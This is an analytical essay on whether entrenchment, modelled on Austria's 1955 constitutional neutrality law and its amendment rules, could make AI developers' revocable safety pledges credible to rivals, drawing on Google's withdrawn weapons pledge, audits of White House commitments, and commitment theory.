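# Austria's 1955 neutrality law as a model for binding AI developers to their pledges

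## Why a pledge its maker can revoke is doubted

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish promises about what they will not build, sell or release. A *non-deployment pledge* is a developer's promise not to release or use an AI system, either at all or until stated conditions are met. A *safety framework* is a longer document that sets out which safeguards a developer will have in place at each level of AI capability. Most of these are *unilateral pledges*, which one party makes without a contract or treaty in which others promise something in return. The company can usually withdraw its promise too, and the people who might rely on it know that.

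States have the same difficulty with their own promises, so some have written them into laws that a later government cannot easily repeal. Austria did this in 1955, when it declared permanent neutrality in a constitutional law. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether a similar constraint could make an AI developer's pledge believable, so an answer has to draw on constitutional theory, company law and the history of neutrality, fields that developed separately.

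### A sincere promise can still fail

Suppose a developer's directors sincerely promise not to release a powerful model until outside testers have cleared it. A year later, a rival releases a comparable model, customers start to leave, and the testers want four more months. Keeping the promise is now much harder than it was when the directors made it. They or their successors may decide that changed circumstances justify revoking it.

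Rivals can foresee this from the start. A rival that would gladly hold back its own model if it trusted the promise goes ahead instead, so the pressure to break the promise comes sooner. This *commitment problem* can arise even if no one lies.

Suppose the maker of a pledge would gain $b$ and lose $c$ by reversing it at some later date. A purely self-interested maker keeps the pledge while $c \geq b$. Outsiders cannot observe the future value of $b$, so they have to guess how large it might become. If $c$ is small, they will believe the pledge in quiet times and doubt it in a race, when they most need it to hold.

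In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define a commitment roughly as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. The political scientist Sánchez-Cuenca likewise identifies two usual forms of commitment, restricting one's own discretion and imposing costs on oneself. The first removes the option of reversal, and the second raises its cost, $c$. The consequences can be severe when neither is available. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped cause the First World War, and that Russia might have averted the conflict if it had been able to commit credibly not to expand.

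The standard illustration of self-binding is the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and they refuse to release him until the ship is out of range. The social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding on this story in 1979 and returned to it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). One of his original conditions, which matters a good deal for companies, is that the act of binding must set off some process in the outside world. Merely resolving to behave well later does not count. A patient who wants to take fewer pills meets this condition if she asks the pharmacist to hand them out a few at a time, but not if she just puts them in another room.

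Elster's later book quotes Spinoza on the political lesson of the Ulysses story. Kings instruct their judges to apply the established laws even against the king's own later commands, so the judges obey him by refusing those commands. On this reading, the crew who refuse to untie Ulysses matter more than the rope. Someone other than the maker of the promise has to be willing to refuse, and the maker has to live with that person's judgement. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron illustrated this second point with a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend, after which what happens depends on what the friend decides.

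Hobbes wrote that a sovereign who is subject only to himself enjoys "not subjection but freedom from the laws" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism*). A board that can rewrite its own safety policy by an ordinary vote is in much the same position. Publishing the policy exposes the company to embarrassment if it retreats, but nobody else can stop the board from changing it.

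The analogy has drawn heavy criticism as an account of constitutions. The essay *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* calls it abortive and reports that even Elster now accepts how little it explains. Elster came to think that a society, unlike a person, has no part with a natural claim to plan for the whole, so talk of a people binding "itself" often hides one group binding another. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, asks whether legislatures that write constitutions bind themselves at all, or bind others and so enlarge their own freedom of action. A company falls between the sailor and the nation. Its board has a recognised right to plan for it, so a company can be said to bind itself more naturally than a nation can. But directors and shareholders change, and a founder who locks in a pledge today is mostly binding successors.

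### Who has to agree to a reversal

*Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, usually by requiring a larger majority or someone else's consent. It changes who must agree before the rule can be reversed, but rarely makes reversal impossible. For a developer's pledge, there are four levels to consider, from weakest to strongest.

| Where the pledge stands | Who must agree to reverse it |
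|---|---|
| Company policy | The board, or the managers to whom the board leaves the matter |
| Charter, the founding document that sets a company's purpose, share classes and amendment rules | Usually the board and the shareholders, plus anyone else whose consent the charter requires |
| Ordinary statute | A simple majority of the legislature, and in many countries a second chamber or a head of state |
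| Constitutional law | A larger majority; in Austria, two thirds of the votes cast in the lower house |

This ranking follows the formal rules, but the actual difficulty depends on who holds the votes. A founder with most of the voting shares may be able to amend a charter almost alone. A governing coalition with two thirds of the seats can amend a constitution nearly as easily as a statute, while an ordinary statute can survive for decades in a deadlocked parliament. The step from charter to statute still differs in kind from the others, because it moves the decision from people who normally have a stake in the company's profits to people outside the company, though the company may lobby them.

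Calling a pledge "binding" can conflate four separate properties: who makes the pledge, whether it binds in law, who can enforce it, and how hard it is to repeal. An ordinary contract, for example, binds in law and the other party can sue on it, but the two parties can easily cancel it by agreement. The Dutch constitution is hard to amend, but courts cannot enforce it against the legislature because they may not refuse to apply a statute on the ground that it is unconstitutional.

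In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI had legal force, but his successor revoked it. Nobody revoked the voluntary commitments that Biden's administration had obtained from AI companies, but their survival means little because nobody can legally enforce them.

### What AI companies have promised

Seven companies signed those commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight promises included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. They were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

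Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done to meet the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the text, and searched what each company had published by 31 December 2024 for evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

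The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its body gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports. The best result, 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, overstates the companies' performance because many of them make no audio or image models and passed by default.

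These numbers measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing, and companies can have good reasons not to publish how they secure their model weights. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnership with the charity Thorn, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study shows that an outsider with months to investigate often could not tell whether a company had kept its word, which is close to the commitment problem. It does not show that the average company broke half its promises. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the companies, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fitted to each kind of company and open to public verification.

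The developers' own safety frameworks are no better protected. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) assesses them together with the White House commitments and those companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and judges that together they fail four of six criteria. One is accountability, which requires that someone can observe the conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost's example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, some months before the company dropped its commitment to pause. Outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, but no external body could object.

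Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Rost concedes that the developers had put more into safety than any law required. But the finding about who can object hardly depends on the ratings. Of the four levels, these documents belong to company policy. Legislation has begun to cover the same companies, but only in part. California's SB 53 requires them to report incidents but, as Rost notes, gives nobody authority over deployment.

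### Google's pledge on weapons

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned in May. The company responded on 7 June with a set of AI principles.

In that document Google said that it "will not design or deploy AI" in four areas. One was weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and another was surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google did not rule out all military work, and said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. A neighbouring clause on technologies likely to cause overall harm let the company proceed where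 the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but the weapons clause had no such exception.

In 2018, Google called its AI principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. One paragraph later, it said it was willing to adapt its approach over time, so readers could not tell how long the standards would stay in force.

Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) and EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) both confirm the date. Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, does not mention weapons. It refers to global competition for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape, and to companies and democratic governments working together to support national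 security. The new principles keep a reference to international law and human rights, and make weighing benefits against risks the general test. Google's freedom to revise its commitments also let it strengthen them, and the same post announced a fuller version of its safety framework, with a new section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control.

EPIC, an American privacy group, called Google's withdrawal of its 2018 pledge a broken promise. That is debatable, because Google withdrew the pledge openly and had reserved the right to adapt, but the distinction matters little to anyone who had relied on it. The 2018 text named no promisee, meaning a party entitled to insist on the pledge, and did not require the consent of anyone outside the company to change it. Staff protest had made reversal difficult in 2018. By 2025, either staff opposition had become a weaker deterrent or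 Google had enough to gain from reversal to outweigh it.

In 2026 the War Department listed Google among eight companies whose AI it would run on classified military networks "for lawful operational use". Under that phrase, the law is the only limit on how the military uses the AI. Google's old pledge allowed so much military work that it might not have ruled out the agreement, but objectors could have cited it. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in 2023, while the pledge still stood, resigned in October over the company's military contracts.

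There are three broad approaches to pledges that their makers can revoke. The first is to entrench them, so that a reversal needs the consent of someone who would not profit from it. The second is to keep them revisable, because a mistaken commitment that nobody can lift is also dangerous. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this danger with the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation. The third is to focus on the outside interests that a reversal would harm rather than on the pledge's legal form. In a similar spirit, Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs's *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) describes how political actors make policies last by strengthening their allies and weakening their opponents.

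## How Austria made neutrality constitutional law in 1955

Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and after the Second World War the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France occupied it. From 1947 to 1955 they negotiated a *State Treaty*, which would restore the country's independence and remove their troops. At a conference in Berlin in early 1954, the Austrian delegates promised to join no military alliance and allow no foreign bases. The Soviet government still wanted to keep troops in Austria until the powers had concluded a peace treaty with Germany, and no such treaty was in sight.

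### From the Moscow Memorandum to the vote

Soviet policy shifted in February 1955, and in April the Austrian chancellor, Julius Raab, led a delegation to Moscow. The talks ended on 15 April with the *Moscow Memorandum*. According to the English version in *Austria's Permanent Neutrality and the United Nations Organization* (1956), the Austrian delegates agreed that their government would make a declaration obliging Austria internationally "to practice in perpetuity a neutrality of the type maintained by Switzerland". The government would put the declaration to parliament once the State Treaty was ratified, and would then seek recognition from other states. It would also welcome a four-power guarantee of Austria's territory and ask the three Western powers to give it. The Soviet ministers promised to recognise the declaration and said they were ready to join the guarantee.

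The Viennese law professor Verdross (1958), in *Die österreichische Neutralität*, denied that the Memorandum was a treaty. Under the Austrian constitution, only the federal president could conclude a political treaty, and only with the lower house's consent. The wording also committed the delegates to work for certain measures but placed no duty on the republic itself. Other lawyers disagreed because they considered any agreement between states a treaty, whatever its form. Verdross still thought the Memorandum was very important because he saw everything Austria did over the following months as carrying it out.

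On 14 May the four foreign ministers declared that their governments would in principle recognise Austrian neutrality, and on 15 May they and their Austrian counterpart signed the State Treaty in Vienna. On 7 June the Nationalrat, the lower house of parliament, unanimously asked the government for a neutrality bill. The treaty came into force on 27 July and gave the occupying armies ninety days to leave. The deadline was 25 October, and the Nationalrat voted on the bill the next day. According to the minutes (Nationalrat, 1955), Raab explained that the government had held the bill back until the last foreign soldier had left, to make clear that parliament was deciding in full freedom.

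Members voted by standing. The presiding officer confirmed that more than half of them were present and that the bill had the two-thirds majority it needed, but the minutes record no count. The two governing parties, the conservative People's Party and the Socialists, voted for it, as did the Communists. The League of Independents, a small opposition party, accepted neutrality in principle but voted against the wording. One member, Stüber, deliberately stayed away. The upper house raised no objection on 28 October, and the law appeared in the Federal Law Gazette as number 211 of 1955.

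As far as the Memorandum shows, putting neutrality into a constitutional law was Austria's own idea. The Soviet side had obtained promises of an international obligation and a decision by parliament, but the Memorandum did not require a two-thirds majority or any particular rank in Austrian law. Raab told the house that a simple resolution asking the government to pursue a neutral foreign policy would have been enough, as it had been in other countries. He said the government went further because it wanted to bind federal and provincial legislatures and administrations, and because ministers owed it to parliament to let it make a decision that the constitution's drafters had not foreseen. Prinke, the member who presented the bill, added that the Constitutional Court would be able to annul any law or official act that conflicted with neutrality.

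Raab also said that the decision "binds not only us, but also our children and children's children". Elster's doubt about self-binding fully applies here, because most of the people the law has constrained had no part in making it. In 1955 it hardly constrained its makers, because the two governing parties held well over two thirds of the seats and could have repealed it together. It would start to constrain them only if they fell out, or if one wanted to leave neutrality and the other did not.

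The government then sent the law to every state with which Austria had diplomatic relations and asked for recognition. Some states recognised Austria's neutrality expressly, and others took note of it without objecting. All four former occupying powers recognised it within seven weeks of the vote, by 14 December 1955, when the United Nations (UN) admitted Austria. The four-power guarantee did not follow, and in 1958 Verdross described it as still unsettled. Austrian lawyers have disagreed from the start about whether the notes also bound Austria in international law.

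### Why neutrality stayed out of the treaty

The State Treaty has no article on neutrality, although everyone who signed it knew a declaration was coming. One reason was that West Germany was joining NATO that spring, which the Soviet Union had been trying to prevent or delay. In *From Non-alignment to Neutrality*, the historian Gehler (2005) quotes a French foreign ministry note of 12 April 1955, the day the Moscow talks opened. Officials warned that a neutralised Austria would be "a constant temptation for West Germany" and would weaken the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. They also expected it to cut the supply lines between Italy and West Germany.

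If the four powers had made neutrality a treaty condition of their withdrawal, they would have created a ready model for a deal on Germany, with neutrality in return for reunification. A declaration that Austria made by itself, after the troops had gone, was harder to use as a precedent. The Austrians understood the worry, and Bruno Kreisky, then a junior minister for foreign affairs, assured West Germany in August 1954 that Austria did not intend its declaration to be "bound by treaty". This evidence is indirect. It shows that Western governments feared the example and that Austria tried to calm them, but not that anyone removed a neutrality clause from a draft for that reason.

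Austrian politicians also had their own reason to keep neutrality out of the treaty. A state can normally escape a treaty duty only if the other parties agree, so a neutrality article would have given each of the four powers a veto over any later change in policy. It would also have given each power a legal ground for complaint whenever Austria did something that power disliked. Karl Gruber, foreign minister until 1953, had been willing to support neutrality only if Austria's own institutions upheld it, without binding agreements with anyone else.

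In the debate of 26 October, Lujo Toncic-Sorinj, a member of the People's Party, placed Austria between Sweden and Switzerland. Sweden was neutral as a matter of policy and could give up its neutrality at any time. Switzerland's neutrality rested on a treaty settlement of 1815 in which the great powers had also taken on duties. Austria had promised more than Sweden by calling its neutrality permanent, but less than Switzerland because its neutrality rested on its own law and not on a treaty. He concluded that the declaration did not limit Austria's sovereignty at all.

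That conclusion is too simple. Toncic-Sorinj himself pointed out that the State Treaty cites the Moscow Memorandum, which deals with neutrality, in Article 22 and in an annex, and he called this a formal link between the two. But his scale is useful for judging a developer's pledge because it separates two easily confused ways of making a promise binding. Under a treaty, Austria would have needed the consent of foreign governments, each with its own interest in the promise, to change it, whereas the constitutional law required only a larger majority than usual in Austria's own parliament.

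Some members thought foreign enforcement dangerous as well as humiliating. Raab said he would still welcome a joint four-power guarantee of Austria's territory. The League's speakers, Stendebach and Kraus, objected that a guarantee would give the powers a licence to intervene. Kraus said that if American aircraft crossed Tyrol, the Soviet Union could say the overflight had violated the neutrality it had guaranteed and use that as a pretext to intervene.

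### "Of her own free will"

In the law's first sentence, Austria declares its neutrality *aus freien Stücken* ("of her own free will" in the standard English version). This phrase caused more argument on 26 October than neutrality itself.

Stendebach called them untrue. He said neutrality was the essential condition for the State Treaty, and the whole world knew it. The Austrian press had described it that way in the spring, and nobody had contradicted it. He thought most Austrians would never have considered such a declaration if they had not needed it to gain their freedom. He asked the house to delete the phrase, partly for accuracy and partly because a later government might cite this supposedly spontaneous wish to justify pulling the country out of Europe altogether. Stüber put the legal objection more sharply, arguing that Parliament had already tied itself to a condition it now had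 to fulfil, so even a unanimous vote would not be free.

The government's supporters replied that Austria had offered in Berlin in 1954 to stay out of alliances, more than a year before Moscow agreed to anything. That was true, and in June 1953 Gruber had already asked the Indian prime minister, Nehru, to sound out the Soviet government about neutrality. But Austria made these approaches to get the occupiers to leave. Gruber said decades later that he had never been wholly convinced of neutrality and had valued it as "a legitimate excuse for a small state". When Toncic-Sorinj claimed that 90 per cent of Austrians wanted neutrality, a member of the League called out that 70 per cent was closer.

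Two days later in the upper house, the rapporteur, Kraker, denied that Austria had traded neutrality for any article of the treaty, according to the minutes of the Bundesrat (1955). As proof, he said that in view of the Austrian declaration, the Soviet negotiators had dropped their plan to exploit the country's main oil deposits for thirty years, because it would not fit with neutral status. This was the oddest defence, because his evidence described just such a trade.

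Helmut Tichy, writing as legal adviser to the Austrian foreign ministry, says in *Austria's Permanent Neutrality* that neutrality was a political precondition of the State Treaty but not a legal requirement, a distinction most lawyers would make. On that reading, "free will" is accurate about legal form but misleading about why Austria became neutral. By 26 October the treaty was in force and the occupying armies had left, so a vote against the bill would have broken a political promise without breaching the treaty.

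Raab had his own reason for insisting on it. In April he had told parliament that the declaration would have special value only if a fully sovereign state made it voluntarily. He reported that the Soviet leaders fully understood this. They had taken a considerable risk by agreeing to withdraw their troops before Austria declared its neutrality. Presumably they relied on what Austria still wanted from them, including support for its admission to the UN.

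A developer's pledge, like Austria's, can be formally voluntary even when made under pressure. A company may announce as its own free choice something that a government or a large customer asked for. Anyone relying on the pledge then needs to know whether anything will keep it in place once the pressure is gone. In Austria's case, the pressure eased on the day of the vote, and neutrality then depended on the text of the law and the rule for amending it.

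### What the text promises

The operative part of the law is three sentences long. The first declares permanent neutrality and states its two purposes, the country's lasting independence and the inviolability of its territory. Statutes do not usually state their purposes, and Raab defended doing so as a deliberate departure from normal drafting. The June resolution had listed a third purpose, maintaining peace and order at home, which the government left out of the bill.

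The important word in the law is *immerwährend*, which means permanent or everlasting. An ordinary neutral stays out of a particular war and has duties only while that war lasts. A permanent neutral promises to stay out of every future war between other states, so it must also avoid peacetime commitments that could draw it into one. Verdross derived three duties from the text, which he considered a complete list. Austria had to observe the law of neutrality in all such wars, defend the country, and accept no alliances or foreign bases. It remained free in its other policies, and its citizens and newspapers could take sides.

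The law spells out the duty to defend the country and the bans on alliances and bases, but it does not define neutrality. Verdross relied on Swiss practice for the rest, because nobody had codified the rules for permanent neutrals. Stendebach considered the missing definition a decisive flaw. He warned that the ministers' reassuring explanations "will drift away and be forgotten", while the text would stay. He noted that after a radio speech by Raab, the chancellor and the interior minister had already disagreed in public about what neutrality would require. His party proposed to state that Austria would join no alliances, grant no bases and otherwise keep its full freedom of action under international law, but the house voted this down.

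Switzerland stayed out of the UN because it thought membership incompatible with its neutrality. Austria had promised neutrality of the Swiss type, but it joined within two months of passing its neutrality law, and all four powers had agreed in advance to support its application. Verdross reconciled Austria's membership with its promise by distinguishing the *law* of neutrality, which binds a permanent neutral, from its *policy*, which the state may choose for itself. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets the state that made the promise decide much of what it promised. A developer that promises not to "deploy" a model keeps similar latitude unless it has settled in advance whether use by its own staff counts.

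In the second sentence, Austria promises to maintain and defend its neutrality with all the means at its disposal. The German original, the Nationalrat's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz vom 26. Oktober 1955 über die Neutralität Österreichs* (1955), simply states that Austria "will maintain and defend" it. The English translation, International Constitutional Law's *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), states that Austria "is resolved to maintain and defend" it. That wording is closer to the June resolution and weaker, because it expresses an intention.

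How much defence the sentence requires depends on the country's means. The State Treaty limited Austria's weapons, and Stüber complained that an army whose guns could reach no further than 30 kilometres could not seriously hope to defend itself in the atomic age. Stendebach wanted the duty to begin only once Austria had regained full control over its armament and could defend itself effectively. The majority preferred a duty that began immediately but whose extent was uncertain. Toncic-Sorinj cited Belgium, whose guaranteed neutrality had collapsed in the First World War, to argue that neutrality lasts only when backed by strength and the will to fight.

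The law's third sentence, its most exact, commits Austria never to join a military alliance or allow foreign states to establish military bases on its territory. Outsiders can check both promises, and neither depends on how neutrality is defined. Prinke specified that the ban applied equally to NATO and the Eastern bloc, and covered troops, airfields and any other military installation. Tichy considers these two prohibitions the part of the law that still matters in practice, after later constitutional changes narrowed the rest.

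A second article makes the federal government responsible for carrying out the law. The English translation is wrong here too, as it authorises the government to pass legislation. The law has no expiry date, no condition under which Austria may withdraw, no named recipient of the promise, and no procedure for deciding whether Austria has broken it. Only the general rule for changing the constitution protects the law from amendment or repeal.

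### How parliament could repeal the law

That rule is Article 44 of the Federal Constitutional Law, Austria's main constitutional text. As the Innsbruck constitutional lawyer Peter Bußjäger (2024) explains in *Neutrality, NATO and the Demos*, repealing the neutrality law would need two thirds of the votes cast in the lower house, with at least half of the members present.

The lower house now has 183 members, and at least 92 must be present to vote on repeal. Repeal needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast, so fewer opponents are needed to block it when fewer members vote.

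| Members voting | Votes needed for repeal | Votes against that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 183 (full house) | 122 | 62 |
| 150 | 100 | 51 |
| 120 | 80 | 41 |
| 92 (bare quorum) | 62 | 31 |

With only the bare quorum present, 62 members could repeal the law, about a third of the house. This is a theoretical minimum, since no opposition would miss a vote on neutrality. But the two-thirds requirement protects a minority only if its members attend, because each absent opponent makes the majority slightly easier to reach. Stüber, an opponent, stayed away in 1955, saying he did not want to spoil a possible unanimous vote.

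The upper house probably could not veto a repeal of neutrality. Its consent is necessary when an amendment reduces the powers of the provinces, and Bußjäger argues that abolishing neutrality would not reduce them. If the neutrality law constrains the provinces at all, repeal would remove that constraint.

Once the lower house has passed a constitutional amendment, a third of the members of either chamber can also demand a referendum. In the lower house that means 61 members, because the third is counted from the whole membership, not from those who voted. At full attendance, it takes 62 opponents to defeat a repeal, but 61 can still send it to the voters. The right matters more if the supporters of repeal have two thirds of the lower house but not of the upper one, because a third of the upper house could then force a popular vote on a law that it had no power to block.

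The lower house can also call a referendum itself, by simple majority. Either way, the result would bind parliament only on that particular bill. If voters rejected the repeal, parliament could legally pass it again, although Bußjäger thinks this politically unrealistic. He also thinks it out of the question that parliament would abandon neutrality without consulting the people in some form. That is a political prediction, since the law requires a referendum only if a third of the members of either chamber demand one.

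The nearest equivalent for a company would be a charter provision that required a two-thirds vote and let a third of the shareholders refer the decision to a wider body. This would stop a narrow majority, but not a founder with more than two thirds of the votes.

### Why repeal needs no automatic referendum, and why NATO might

Austrian constitutional law has an even stronger level of protection. Scholars derive from the constitution the *basic principles* that Austria is a democracy, a republic, a federation and a state under the rule of law. Some add the protection of fundamental rights and the separation of powers. An amendment that removes one of these principles counts as a total revision and must go to a referendum, whether or not anyone asks for one. Accession to the European Union (EU) was a total revision, and the voters approved it.

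According to Bußjäger, scholars largely agree that neutrality does not belong on this list. Their main argument is that adding a basic principle would have been a total revision of the constitution, which would have required a referendum, and parliament held none in 1955. Prinke told the house that no referendum was needed because the law supplemented the constitution. Since it neither changed nor suspended any existing part, he said, it was not an amendment in the relevant sense, whether total or partial. His reasoning shows that the lawmakers did not believe they were altering the foundations of the state.

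Prevailing doctrine in Austria rejects the argument that neutrality has since grown into a basic principle of the constitution, perhaps as part of what it means for Austria to be a sovereign republic. Politicians who want neutrality to have that rank have therefore tried to legislate for it. A popular initiative to do so in 2006 gathered 258,281 signatures, 4.28 per cent of eligible voters, but parliament is not obliged to act on such initiatives. The right-wing Freedom Party has since introduced a bill with the same aim.

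The lawmakers of 1955 did not ask voters to approve neutrality, so their successors need not ask voters before ending it. The law is about as hard to repeal as it was to adopt. The same problem faces anyone who wants a strongly entrenched pledge but adopts it through an easy procedure. If a board can adopt a commitment without an outside group's consent, it will be hard to argue later that only that group can release the board from it.

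Bußjäger nevertheless believes that Austria could not join NATO without a referendum, whatever the rank of the neutrality law. The constitution gives the Austrian army the task of defending Austria. As a NATO member, the country would have to treat an attack on any ally as an attack on itself, and the government would gain the power to use the army for something other than defending Austrian territory. NATO could also set up bases in Austria. He thinks these changes would intrude on national sovereignty so seriously that they would gravely alter the republican principle. If he is right, NATO membership would require a two-thirds majority in both chambers and the approval of the voters.

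Bußjäger answers the main objections. NATO's treaty lets each member decide what help it considers necessary, and the alliance takes decisions by consensus, so an Austrian government could in theory refuse to fight. Bußjäger replies that in practice it could hardly hold back, and that its representative would still be helping to decide how the Austrian army is used. EU members already owe one another assistance against armed attack, but that duty allows for neutral states, and joining NATO would extend it to more countries. The weak point in his argument is the step from sovereignty to the republican principle. He denies that neutrality became part of that principle, but he holds that the principle protects sovereignty enough to rule out joining an alliance without a popular vote. The two positions are compatible, because a state that gives up neutrality can remain outside every alliance,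 but a court might not accept the second. If he is right, Austria's parliament could withdraw the 1955 promise by itself but would need a popular vote before joining a military alliance, which is the main thing the promise forbids.

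## The case for entrenching a developer's pledge

A developer may gain more from its rivals' trust than it loses by giving up the power to back out of its pledge. Nobody appears to have proposed the Austrian model for AI developers, so the arguments for it come from writers who defended parts of it for other purposes.

### The power to make a promise

Textbooks list a right to sue and a "right" to be sued among the rights of corporations. The economist Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a company should want the second because "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Few people would do business with a company they could not take to court.

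Schelling's main example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to buy it for $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit doesn't help, because the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the paperwork. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 is now his actual limit.

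As Schelling points out, the bet has a weakness, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. A contract like this moves the bargaining to someone else, and helps only if that person is harder to reach or has less reason to give way. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much. A developer's promise to a single customer not to release a model has the same weakness, because the developer can pay the customer to let it off. If the developer needs the agreement of two thirds of a large and varied body, it has many more people to win over.

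Schelling also gives an example from public law, in which a statute fixes the American government's position in a negotiation. If Congress clearly will not meet in time to change the statute, foreign governments can see that the negotiators cannot yield. Austria's two-thirds rule does much the same for neutrality. But the essay is theory with illustrations, and Schelling concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether people in such cases bound themselves on purpose.

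### What English kings gained by giving up control

In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent on its own authority, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money.

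North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use loans like this one to explain why unlimited power made English kings poor borrowers. A ruler can win trust by building a record of responsible behaviour, or by accepting rules that leave no room to break a promise. North and Weingast think the first method has very seldom worked. A good reputation is valuable because it brings future loans, but a king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about them. A developer that is running out of money, or about to fall permanently behind its rivals, is in much the same position.

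After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The first long-term loans, in the early 1690s, carried 14 per cent interest, but the rate fell to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade and to 3 per cent by the 1730s. Because the government was borrowing far more at lower rates, North and Weingast conclude that lenders thought the risk had fallen. The king benefited from no longer being able to break his promises to lenders. He could still change the terms in an emergency, but only if Parliament, which represented wealth holders, agreed.

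Other economic historians dispute the evidence. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, which shares its main title with the paper it disputes, find that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that interest rates moved with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the importance of 1688 but credits a different set of reforms. If Sussman and Yafeh are right, lenders took decades to trust the new arrangement, whereas an AI developer's rivals may have only a year or two to decide whether to trust its pledge. The growth of the debt is harder to dismiss, although a government fighting France would have tried to borrow more under any constitution.

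North and Weingast do not think the restrictions worked alone. They argue that a constitution lasts only if the main parties still have reason to keep the bargain after making it. Parliamentary forces had already removed two kings, so the threat to remove a third was believable. Parliament also agreed to give William III enough tax revenue to fight his war, which took away the main motive for seizing people's money. The equivalent for a developer would be payments from customers, investors or a government for as long as the pledge stands, so that it is less desperate for money when it is tempted to break the pledge.

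### What a rival has to believe

Suppose a rival developer would lose 30 by holding back its own model, in whatever units it counts profit and safety. It would gain 50 from holding back if the first developer kept its pledge, because both would then avoid a dangerous race. If $p$ is the chance that the first developer keeps its word, the rival holds back when

$$50p \geq 30, \quad \text{that is, when } p \geq 0.6.$$

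Suppose the board can revoke the pledge by an ordinary vote, and the rival sees a 30% chance that the pledge will be kept. By holding back, the rival would expect to gain 15 and lose 30, so it releases its model. Now suppose that revoking the pledge takes a two-thirds vote of some wider body, and the rival puts the chance at 75%. The expected gain is now 37.5, which exceeds the loss by 7.5, so the developer gets its rival to hold back by giving up the option of revoking the pledge by an ordinary board vote.

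The figures are invented, and the result depends mainly on the demanding assumption that the two-thirds rule raises the pledge's chance of surviving from 30% to 75%. A board that keeps its pledge 30% of the time wants to break it in the other 70% of cases. For the pledge to survive 75% of the time, the voters would have to refuse about 64% of the board's requests for release. Even to reach the rival's threshold of 60%, they would have to refuse about 43%. Shareholders who expect to profit from the release might refuse far less often, so the choice of voters matters at least as much as the size of the majority.

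The example also assumes that the rival gains nothing from the pledge if it goes ahead with its own release. In a real market it might do very well by releasing alone while the first developer kept its word. Call that gain $g$. The rival now holds back only if $50p - 30 \geq gp$, which means

$$p \geq \frac{30}{50 - g}.$$

With $g = 10$, the rival holds back only if there is at least a 75% chance that the pledge will be kept, which the two-thirds rule barely provides. With $g = 20$, the rival must be certain that it will be kept. If $g$ is any larger, the rival releases its model however firm the pledge is. Entrenchment therefore helps only with rivals who would like to hold back but are afraid to, not with those who would rather have the market to themselves.

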